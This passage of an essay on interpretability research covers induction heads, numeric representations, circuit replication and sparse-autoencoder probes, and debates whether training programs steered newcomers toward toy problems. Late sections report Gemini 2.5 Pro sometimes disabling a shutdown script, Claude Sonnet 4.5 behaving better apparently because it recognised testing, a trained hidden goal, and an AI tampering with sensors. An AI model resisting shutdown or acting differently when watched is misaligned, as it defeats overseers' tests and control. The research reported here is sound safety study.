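This measure rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period in both small and large models.

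Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments that changed the models. They let each head match against a mixture of a token and the one before it, so that induction heads no longer needed a previous token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier in training than before. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

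Olsson and colleagues called their case for large models circumstantial. They did not run the removal experiment on their full-scale models, so the evidence there was mainly the matching timing, based on only about 15 saved copies of each model. They also found some suggestive examples, including a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-sequence test. When this head read a sentence in English, French and German, it also attended to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next.

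Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran the missing kind of experiment on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined in-context learning differently, as accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with ten examples. A shorter invented prompt shows why the definition matters:

hot → cold, tall → short, big →

The answer is "small", but neither "big" nor "small" has appeared before, so a head that only copies has nothing to copy. Something in the model has to represent the task, "give the opposite". Other researchers had found heads, called function-vector heads, that seem to do this. The test for such a head is to shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, patch in the head's average output from correct prompts, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

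The same head can score fairly high on both tests, so removing one kind of head can also remove some of the other. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so studying only that model would have given the wrong picture of the larger ones.

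The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Much of the dispute is therefore about which ability "in-context learning" refers to. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reported a similar split. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more in all three models compared, while induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens in the two models with unusual designs.

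Induction heads remain important when a model must retrieve information from the prompt in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing induction heads impaired list recall more than removing random heads did. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performing at chance on artificial sequences, and badly weakened a 3-billion-parameter model.

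In the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but never the reverse. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still appear.

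### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Earlier work had shown that networks trained on this task arrange the numbers in a circle. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained only on modular addition and proposed that it adds two numbers by adding their angles on the circle.

Take 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees:

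| | Hour | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| b | 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| a + b | 2 | 420°, the same as 60° | 0.5 | 0.87 |

A network doesn't store angles, but it can store the cosine and sine of each number and combine them with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

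Only the hour 2 has this cosine and sine. The method needs no special rule for passing 12, because a full turn returns the angle to its starting point.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found signs of this method in three models trained on general text: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so there was no obvious reason to expect it in a language model. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively.

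The models seem to place each number on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination a helix. The table shows where the numbers in 37 + 48 = 85 fall on each circle.

| Period | 37 | 48 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 37 | 48 | 85 |

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the answer is odd or even. The line can separate 85 from 185, which fall at the same point on every circle.

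A pattern in the activations may have nothing to do with how the model gets its answer, as Hanna and colleagues found with the number line in GPT-2 small. Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix for addition. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation there with the right number's activation, rebuilt from the helix alone. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine dimensions, the same number as the helix. So the helix holds most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the standard summary on three other tasks, including integer division, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

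When GPT-J adds two numbers, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix that represents the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

The evidence is weakest for the middle step, where the clock method calls for multiplying cosines and sines. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the MLPs receive the helices for a and b and produce one for a + b, but could not find the multiplication itself. Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the one-layer model either. Other researchers found that some one-layer models use a different method, nicknamed "Pizza". Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three language models and argued that these models rely on a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other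 two models.

The small model was still useful because it gave the researchers something to look for, but other small models could have done the same. Quirke and Barez's one-layer addition model works column by column and looks up carries. The difference in method probably comes from the input. GPT-J reads each number up to 361 as a single token, as the modular addition model does, whereas Quirke and Barez's model reads one digit at a time. Google's Gemma 2 9B also splits numbers into digits, so it must do something more than the clock method, and the column-by-column model may be a better guide to it. A beginner who chooses a toy model therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which large models it could resemble.

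### The IOI circuit in the Pythia models

Many of the beginners' papers were about circuits, so it is important to know whether the best-known circuit exists outside GPT-2 small. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests this most directly. Michael Hanna had begun the greater-than study at REMIX the year before.

They used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest of these has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small but different training data, so it also tests whether the circuit depends on how the model was trained. The team worked out the circuit in that model first, then measured whether the larger ones relied on the same steps. For each step they calculated:

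share explained = effect of disabling the heads in the proposed step / effect of disabling everything that could feed into it

The shares were generally above 50% in every model, and they were above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. All the models had name movers and S-inhibition heads, so the basic method held over a 17-fold range of sizes.

Some details did not hold in larger models. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though the larger ones do. Larger models also tend to use more components, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on this task.

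The most interesting difference is in the negative name movers. In the Pythia models, heads of the same kind help the model by lowering the score of the wrong name instead of the correct one. McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression would explain this, because the wrong name occurs more often in the sentence. Copy suppression carried over as a general description of these heads, but the label "negative name mover" from the original task would have been misleading.

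A head's role can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and the model performed as well as before. A map of numbered heads, like the one for GPT-2 small, therefore describes one model at one point in its training, though the roles it identifies might apply elsewhere.

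Tigges and colleagues note that all their models belong to one family and that their four tasks were easy enough for small models. All but the weakest models ended training with similar scores, so the larger ones probably didn't need a different method. Nobody can repeat the comparison on a task that small models fail, because there would be no small-model circuit to compare. The largest circuit in the study is in a model about 145 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Lan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 small with Llama-2-7B includes a somewhat larger model than any in that study, but shows only that a few heads have similar roles.

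### Sparse autoencoders

In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and found many features that people could interpret. The method seemed to offer a way around superposition. By 2024 Anthropic had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI had applied it to GPT-4. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling the method to larger models as one of its two main goals.

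Researchers could therefore train autoencoders on very large models. It was harder to tell whether the features were useful, because nobody knows a language model's true features. Researchers relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds an activation, or whether another language model can describe what a feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) casts doubt on both. In many settings, autoencoders trained on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored about as well as those trained on the original trained models.

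The DeepMind team decided to try a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 forum post, tested whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Nanda, Conmy and Callum McDougall were among the co-authors. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activation vector x. They compared it with a probe that can use only k of the autoencoder's features, whose strengths are f:

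linear probe: score = w · x + b

sparse probe: score = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₖfₖ + b

The linear probe can use any direction in the activations, so it should do well on prompts like those in its training data. But it might also pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe has fewer chances to pick these up. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on new kinds of prompts if its features matched real concepts in the model.

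They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, and the test set had jailbreaks that the training set did not. Some harmless prompts were also difficult, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and new prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

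A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activation. The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information about harmful intent, which helps explain the failure.

Two fellows in Nanda's MATS stream reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of datasets. One was Subhash Kantamneni, first author on the addition paper. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoder probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. An earlier post had been more hopeful, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* the researchers called the new results "substantially more negative".

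Sam Marks, who had used autoencoder features to build circuits, objected that probing was a poor test. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe, because nothing guarantees that a classifier with fewer concepts will work better on new data. In reply, the DeepMind side accepted that autoencoders need not have won, but argued that such a large gap suggested they had missed the right concepts. The reconstruction result supports the reply, because that result doesn't depend on using only a few features.

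Model size does not seem to be the main problem with autoencoders, since they also lost information in GPT-2 small, and BatchTopK improved them in both a small model and a larger one. The early results on small models mostly concerned whether people could interpret the features, and that was a poor guide to whether the features would be useful.

After these results, Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. The autoencoders had helped the team find that the harmful and harmless prompts in its own data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket.

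The signs from 2026 suggest the same, though they come mostly from a small group of people. Conmy wanted MATS fellows to test techniques against simpler methods, and autoencoders no longer appeared in that year's titles on Nanda's publication list. But ARENA's new exercises on attribution graphs still depend on splitting a model into features.

### Whether methods and skills carry over

Methods for finding circuits have a better record on larger models than autoencoders. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in all 12 of their models with essentially the test that ARENA students learn, run through TransformerLens. Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching on GPT-J much as a beginner would on GPT-2 small.

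Researchers have to take shortcuts with larger models. GPT-J has more than 440,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated the effects with attribution patching. Tigges and colleagues also used estimates, but still left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the compute required. A student who has practised only on GPT-2 small may never have had to check whether an estimate is good enough.

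There is much weaker evidence that a researcher's skills carry over to larger models. Several people, including Hanna, Conmy and McDougall, began with small models and later did respected work on larger ones, so early work on GPT-2 is no barrier. But their careers don't show that it is good preparation, because selective programs and employers had picked them out, and they might have learned just as quickly by starting with a larger model.

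A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A course could have half its students practice techniques on GPT-2 small and the other half practice the same techniques on a model with several billion parameters, then give everyone an unfamiliar problem in a large model. Neither ARENA's reports nor MATS's published analyses include such a comparison.

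## Whether these routes drew effort towards peripheral questions

Several critics think interpretability researchers have spent too much effort on peripheral questions, such as how a model chooses between two names, because the answers would do little to help people understand capable models or make them safe. Such a finding can matter little even if it holds in larger models. The basic method behind the IOI circuit also appears in a model about 23 times the size of GPT-2 small, but knowing how a model chooses between two names doesn't tell anyone whether it is lying.

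Critics argue that the entry routes drew more effort towards peripheral questions. In their account, newcomers choose problems they can finish, and mentors, funders and conferences reward finished work. The people who stay in the field then choose more problems of the same kind, until work on easy questions makes up most of the field's output.

### How easy questions could take over

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described this kind of selection in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2024. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who enter the field through MATS or a similar program. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets some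 small but tangible results, feels he is making progress, and keeps his funding.

The numbers below are invented to show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between hard and easy problems. A hard project has a 10% chance of producing a result, and an easy one has a 70% chance. Those who get a result do another project of the same kind, and everyone else leaves.

| Stage (invented numbers) | People on hard problems | People on easy problems | Share on easy problems |
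|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one project | 5 | 35 | 88% |
| After two projects | 0.5 | 24.5 | 98% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of easy to hard by 7, although nobody in the example prefers easy problems or thinks they matter more. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but objects that selection would favour them either way.

The example assumes that nobody changes the kind of problem they work on. If the 35 people who finished an easy project all moved on to a hard one, and their experience raised their chance of success from 10% to 30%, about ten would solve a hard problem. That is twice as many as the five who succeeded by starting with one, though each would have needed two projects. Whether easy first projects draw effort towards peripheral questions therefore depends more on what people work on afterwards than on the first projects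 themselves.

Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems without any pressure from funders. In another of his examples, Carol realises that if an AI system tampers with its sensors, the humans relying on them may never notice that something has gone wrong. She briefly wonders how to tackle this without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to an easier problem before coming up with a justification for doing so.

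He mainly blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thinks typical science undergraduates lack the background to make progress on the hardest problems, which takes roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right, a better problem list would help only a little, because the same people would avoid its harder entries.

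One commenter replied that a field can advance quickly even if most of its work is useless. The commenter estimated that at least 90% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI, and recalled that many academics had disliked GPT-2. Bad incentives and weak papers therefore don't show that a field is failing.

A reply that appears to be Wentworth's largely exempts interpretability from his criticism. He thought most of the work was poor, but that the selection pressures were not too bad. He wrote that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His post therefore explains well how selection could work, but is weak evidence that selection has ruined interpretability.

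### Explanations other than the entry routes

Even if interpretability researchers did favour easy questions, the entry routes might not be the reason. The main alternatives make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Entry routes | People who came through them stay on easy questions longer than similar people who did not |
| Limited computing power | Well-funded teams mostly avoid the problem |
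| Academic incentives | University researchers favour tidy tasks whether or not they took a course |
| Available tools | Researchers change models soon after the software supports larger ones |

Limited computing power can't fully explain why researchers worked on peripheral questions. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had experienced researchers, large models and plenty of computing power, yet spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. It judged progress mainly by an easily measured number, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The team later called this a significant tactical error, because it could not say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error would allow anyone to do.

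The timing suggests that the routes were not the original cause either. Stephen Casper (scasper), who set the reverse-engineering challenges that some hackathon entrants tried, published a long critique of the field in 2023. Most of the papers he criticised came out before Nanda's list of December 2022, some years before, and many were by established researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. Newcomers seem to have picked up their preference for small, tidy problems from researchers they admired.

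The routes could still have spread that taste. Casper thought correcting the field's priorities was especially important because of recent efforts to bring in many junior researchers. ARENA's organisers also suspected that interpretability was popular partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it.

To have done harm, the routes must also have drawn participants away from more useful work. Studying GPT-2 did not take someone away from an important safety problem if they would otherwise have taken an unrelated software job.

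### How strongly interpretability attracted newcomers

The most direct figures are in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an August 2023 forum post by Charbel-Raphaël, who was teaching AI safety courses in France. He reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA in June 2023 were on interpretability. The subject took up eight of the 24 taught days, so about five projects would have been on it if they had been divided in proportion to teaching time.

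He also reports that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Participants chose to enter, so the figure suggests that many already wanted to work on interpretability. The first interpretability hackathon took place before Nanda published his list, so the list can't explain that event's popularity.

Charbel-Raphaël also gives some evidence of steering. He says he directed too many people to interpretability and was trying to correct this. At the last three bootcamps run by ML4Good, a training program he was involved in, all the students started out interested in interpretability. He compares the subject to a honeypot that attracts technical people who would mostly do more good elsewhere. He adds that interpretability streams at MATS were among the most competitive, and that people who tried hard to get in and failed sometimes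 lost motivation.

All these figures cover only whether people chose interpretability as a subject. They don't show whether people chose small models or whether their questions were peripheral. An ARENA project on a small maze-solving network and one on truthfulness in GPT2-XL both count towards the total, though they might differ considerably in value.

### Toy tasks and weak tests

Casper's main complaint was that researchers kept explaining networks that did trivial tasks. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, but most programmers could write a few lines of code that find the repeated name in an IOI sentence and output the other one. Researchers studying such a task have an unrealistic advantage because they can guess the algorithm before looking inside the model. They would probably have no such guess when investigating a dangerous failure of an advanced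 system. In a later comment, Casper said that failing to see how hard it is to come up with this guess had led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

He also objected that papers rarely explained how their authors had chosen the task. Suppose a team looks at 20 behaviours and writes up the two with clean explanations. Readers see two successes and no failures, although the method worked only 10% of the time. A beginner who follows the sensible advice to drop a project that isn't going well will produce the same bias without meaning to.

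Finding components that can do a task may not be very impressive. Casper cites a 2020 study by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks to perform tasks only by removing the parameters that didn't help. A researcher who searches a large model for a part that does a chosen task may therefore find one even if the model normally works another way. Casper wanted tests of whether an explanation helps people make new predictions, control the model or replace it with a simpler program.

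He praised parts of the work he criticised, such as the removal tests in the IOI study, and thought Nanda's study of modular addition left little room for doubt. He also supported exploratory work on toy models, but did not want it to take up most of the field's effort.

The clear advantage of toy tasks is that researchers can check the answer, as Quirke and Barez did with their addition model. In a large model, researchers often don't know whether an output was a lie or a mistake, which makes any lie detector hard to test. This is a good reason to try new methods on easy tasks first, but it doesn't justify staying with those tasks. Casper's argument therefore still holds as a complaint about the share of effort spent on toy tasks.

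Casper wanted researchers to concentrate on automating the search for explanations, since experts can't inspect a huge model by hand. A commenter thought this was too strict, and that human judgement could still play a part as long as the labour grew much more slowly than the network. By that standard, a search that needed five people and months of work to find a circuit in GPT-2 small is a poor example for future work, but a partly automated method tested on the same circuit might be a good one.

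### Whether anyone could use the answers

Charbel-Raphaël went further and questioned the purpose of most interpretability research. Many people hoped to use it to detect deception, but he could not see how a circuit like the one for IOI would help. He put the field at level two on Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability technology, on which only the top two levels would do much against deception.

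He also pointed to Redwood's causal scrubbing of induction heads in a two-layer model. After refining their explanation four times, the researchers recovered 86% of the model's performance, but did not expect to find an explanation that people could fully understand. Because such a small model was this hard to explain, he saw little hope of reverse-engineering GPT-4. He thought other methods, such as testing a model's behaviour or reading its written reasoning, would usually serve the same purpose better.

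Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented on Charbel-Raphaël's post that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs make things possible that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls the post well argued but disagrees with it. Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund some research without a clear use. It helps less in deciding how many of ARENA's 16 projects should have been on interpretability, because the same defence applies to any basic research.

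In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël withdrew some of his claims. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought publishing interpretability research was likely to be harmful. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task, except where understanding the model was the goal. He was pleased that ARENA, MATS and ML4Good had broadened their teaching.

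*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, is the harshest of these verdicts. They argue that years of effort have given no insight into how AI behaves because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. They open with DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their newsletter version overstates this as a retreat from mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

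A claim that strong has at least two good counterexamples. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a contest in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that used a sparse autoencoder won easily. Other researchers extracted a concept from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, who said they had learned something new.

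Nanda's team later pointed out that contestants in the hidden-goal contest had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. Neither result came from a toy model or GPT-2. Both support interpretability, but they are little evidence of whether small-model projects were a good use of beginners' time.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University answers a milder version of the criticism. He accepts that people who see AI as an engineering field, in which concrete results matter more than understanding, may reasonably avoid investing too much in interpretability. But he argues that they should still hope someone else is pursuing it, in case they are wrong.

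### What Nanda blames

Nanda wrote the 2022 list, supervised many MATS projects and supplied much of ARENA's early interpretability material, so his change of view is important evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He once hoped researchers might understand everything important inside a model. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being enormously important, and now thinks it has a high chance of being of medium importance.

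In an earlier interview, he said people were making a crucial mistake when they wrote detailed proposals about toy models with no plan to check whether real language models work the same way. His own list had done little to prevent this, since few of its problems required such a check.

In a December 2025 essay on its new approach, his team advised researchers to identify a goal that matters for making advanced AI safe, then choose a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested.

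Nanda described Anthropic's remedy as extremely simple. It was almost the same calculation that he recommends to beginners on GPT-2 small, but it replaced the happy and sad prompts with one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When researchers subtracted the resulting difference from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. According to the essay, the difference might also contain something related to misalignment, so removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour, though the team doesn't think this happened.

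The overlap with the beginners' exercise is good evidence that people can learn a useful technique on a small model. Anthropic's remedy also required little of the earlier research. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simple difference, even though many researchers had hoped the autoencoders would find cleaner directions for changing a model's behaviour.

The essay recommends starting new research in settings that resemble future AI systems, and excludes toy models and GPT-2 small because their quirks may not generalise. Projects on such models can still be worthwhile, but the team expects a more convincing justification for them. About half the problems on Nanda's old list call for models of this size.

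Nanda attributes the field's narrow focus mostly to its founders and their ideas. He told 80,000 Hours that "founder effects and historical biases" had led people to neglect broader ways of understanding a model. When the field began, a few small groups were trying to understand individual neurons, while many outsiders doubted that a model's internals could reveal anything. In his talk on the new approach, he said the field had become attached to a few narrow plans, such as understanding a model so completely that any deception would be noticed. According to the essay, researchers are also drawn to work they find intellectually satisfying. Beginners' projects are not among the causes given, though Nanda's list and mentoring were obvious ways for the founders' preferences to reach new people.

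Hendrycks gave a similar but less friendly explanation in a comment on the essay. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly but said anyone could have foreseen the outcome. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who had led much of the early work and was Nanda's boss at Anthropic.

Nanda's advice may have been right in 2022, even though he later changed his mind. Researchers had theorised for years about models that recognise when they are being tested, but they observed only minor cases before 2025, so no beginner could have studied this behaviour in 2022. Nanda also still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go. The stronger criticism is that people kept working on small models after better options became available, but his history doesn't show how many did.

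### Whether the new approach has the same fault

Ngo repeated a version of his earlier objection in the comments on the essay. He thinks asking how each project will make AI safe leads people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. He said much of AI safety now aims only for small improvements, and that from outside it looks as if everyone has given up.

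Rohin Shah, whom the essay thanks for shaping the team's views, replied that many people believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress in the world happens that way. Another commenter distrusted scientific curiosity for a different reason: it had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a problem closer to Wentworth's. Interpretability methods take extra effort, but researchers now judge them against simpler methods that don't look inside the model. Projects survive if they win this comparison, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding. A program that rewards measurable success on safety tasks could therefore steer newcomers just as strongly as one that rewards tidy circuits.

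The team's study of models that resist being shut down illustrates both sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have switched it off before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, in which the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied. They got a useful answer quickly, but stopped without learning anything about the model's internal computations.

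This study also weakens the argument that beginners need small models because they lack computing power. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people outside large companies could easily do similar work by studying open reasoning models, or just by talking to a model. Good open reasoning models did not exist when he wrote his list.

The essay allows some curiosity-driven work, suggesting that researchers explore freely for a fixed period, usually about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found. Early-career researchers should usually start with a provisional task and be ready to change it. A team at Anthropic that Nanda admires explores first and mainly uses such tasks as a final check, but its members are experienced enough to rely on their own judgement. Starting with a task is probably better for a beginner, because it gives some warning that a project has become an interesting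 dead end.

### When a small model is worth the time

Small models still have a reasonable defence as a cheap way to explore. Because each experiment takes less time, a researcher can try many ideas and test only the promising ones on a larger model. Whether this pays off depends on how often the findings hold up:

small-model findings per week = s × t / (c + s × k)

Here s is the chance that a project produces a finding, t is the share of findings that hold in a capable model, c is the length of the project in weeks, and k is the number of weeks needed to check a finding. In an invented example, a small-model project takes two weeks and has a 50% chance of producing a finding, and checking that finding takes four more weeks. A large-model project takes eight weeks and has a 25% chance of producing one.

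| Share of small-model findings that hold | Confirmed findings per 100 weeks, small model first | Findings per 100 weeks, large model only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Starting small is better only if more than a quarter of the findings hold in capable models. A researcher who skipped the checks would report 25 findings in 100 weeks and look far more productive, but nobody would know which of them did. Nanda warned about this mistake, and programs that count papers would reward it.

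The value of t is unknown, because the results that researchers have tested in larger models are mostly famous ones. The calculation also treats all findings as equally important, which the critics dispute. The IOI circuit largely passed its test in the Pythia models, but Charbel-Raphaël's question about its use applies equally to the larger versions.

Small networks also make mistakes easier to catch. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one of his own toy-model papers had found what looked like good evidence for an explanation, but later work showed that it had missed important details. Other researchers could retrain the same kind of network with little compute and correct him. The error also shows that experienced researchers can misread even a tiny network trained on a known task.

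The strongest scientific reason to continue is that full reverse-engineering might still succeed. Nanda's team says it can't rule this out, and wants some researchers to keep trying. Small networks are a natural place to start, because a method that can't completely explain one is unlikely to explain a much larger model. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried to turn explanations of small networks into proofs, which reveals whatever the explanations left out. Most beginner projects don't include such a demanding test, so this argument supports a few ambitious projects much better than it supports finding another circuit in GPT-2.

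### A study that could settle it

To find out whether the routes steered people, researchers could take a random sample of interpretability papers from each year since 2020. They would record the largest model each paper studied, the computing power available to its authors and how the lead author entered the field, then follow each author's work for several years. The case that the routes steered people would look much stronger if people from courses and mentorship programs were still studying small models in their third paper, while similar people who had entered through a PhD had moved to larger ones.

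Model size is only a rough guide to importance, so the study would also need experts to rate the questions. They should see each question without the authors' names or the result, and say whether any plausible answer would change how developers test, monitor or train a capable model. If the experts often disagreed, "peripheral" would be too vague to support the charge. The researchers could also count how often other teams later used each finding or method on a larger model, with separate counts for findings and methods because methods tend to spread further.

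The sample would have to be fairly large. If 60% of people from the routes and 45% of the comparison group were still working on small models, a study would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 60% and 30%, about 40 in each group would be enough. Only some MATS fellows work on interpretability, so the study would probably need to combine several programs.

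ARENA could test part of this criticism sooner, because it has reduced interpretability's share of the teaching since 2023. If teaching strongly influences what people work on, the share of projects on interpretability should have fallen well below 14 out of 16. Interest in the subject may also have changed for other reasons, so ARENA would need to know what participants wanted to work on before the course. It could add this question to its existing pre-course survey.
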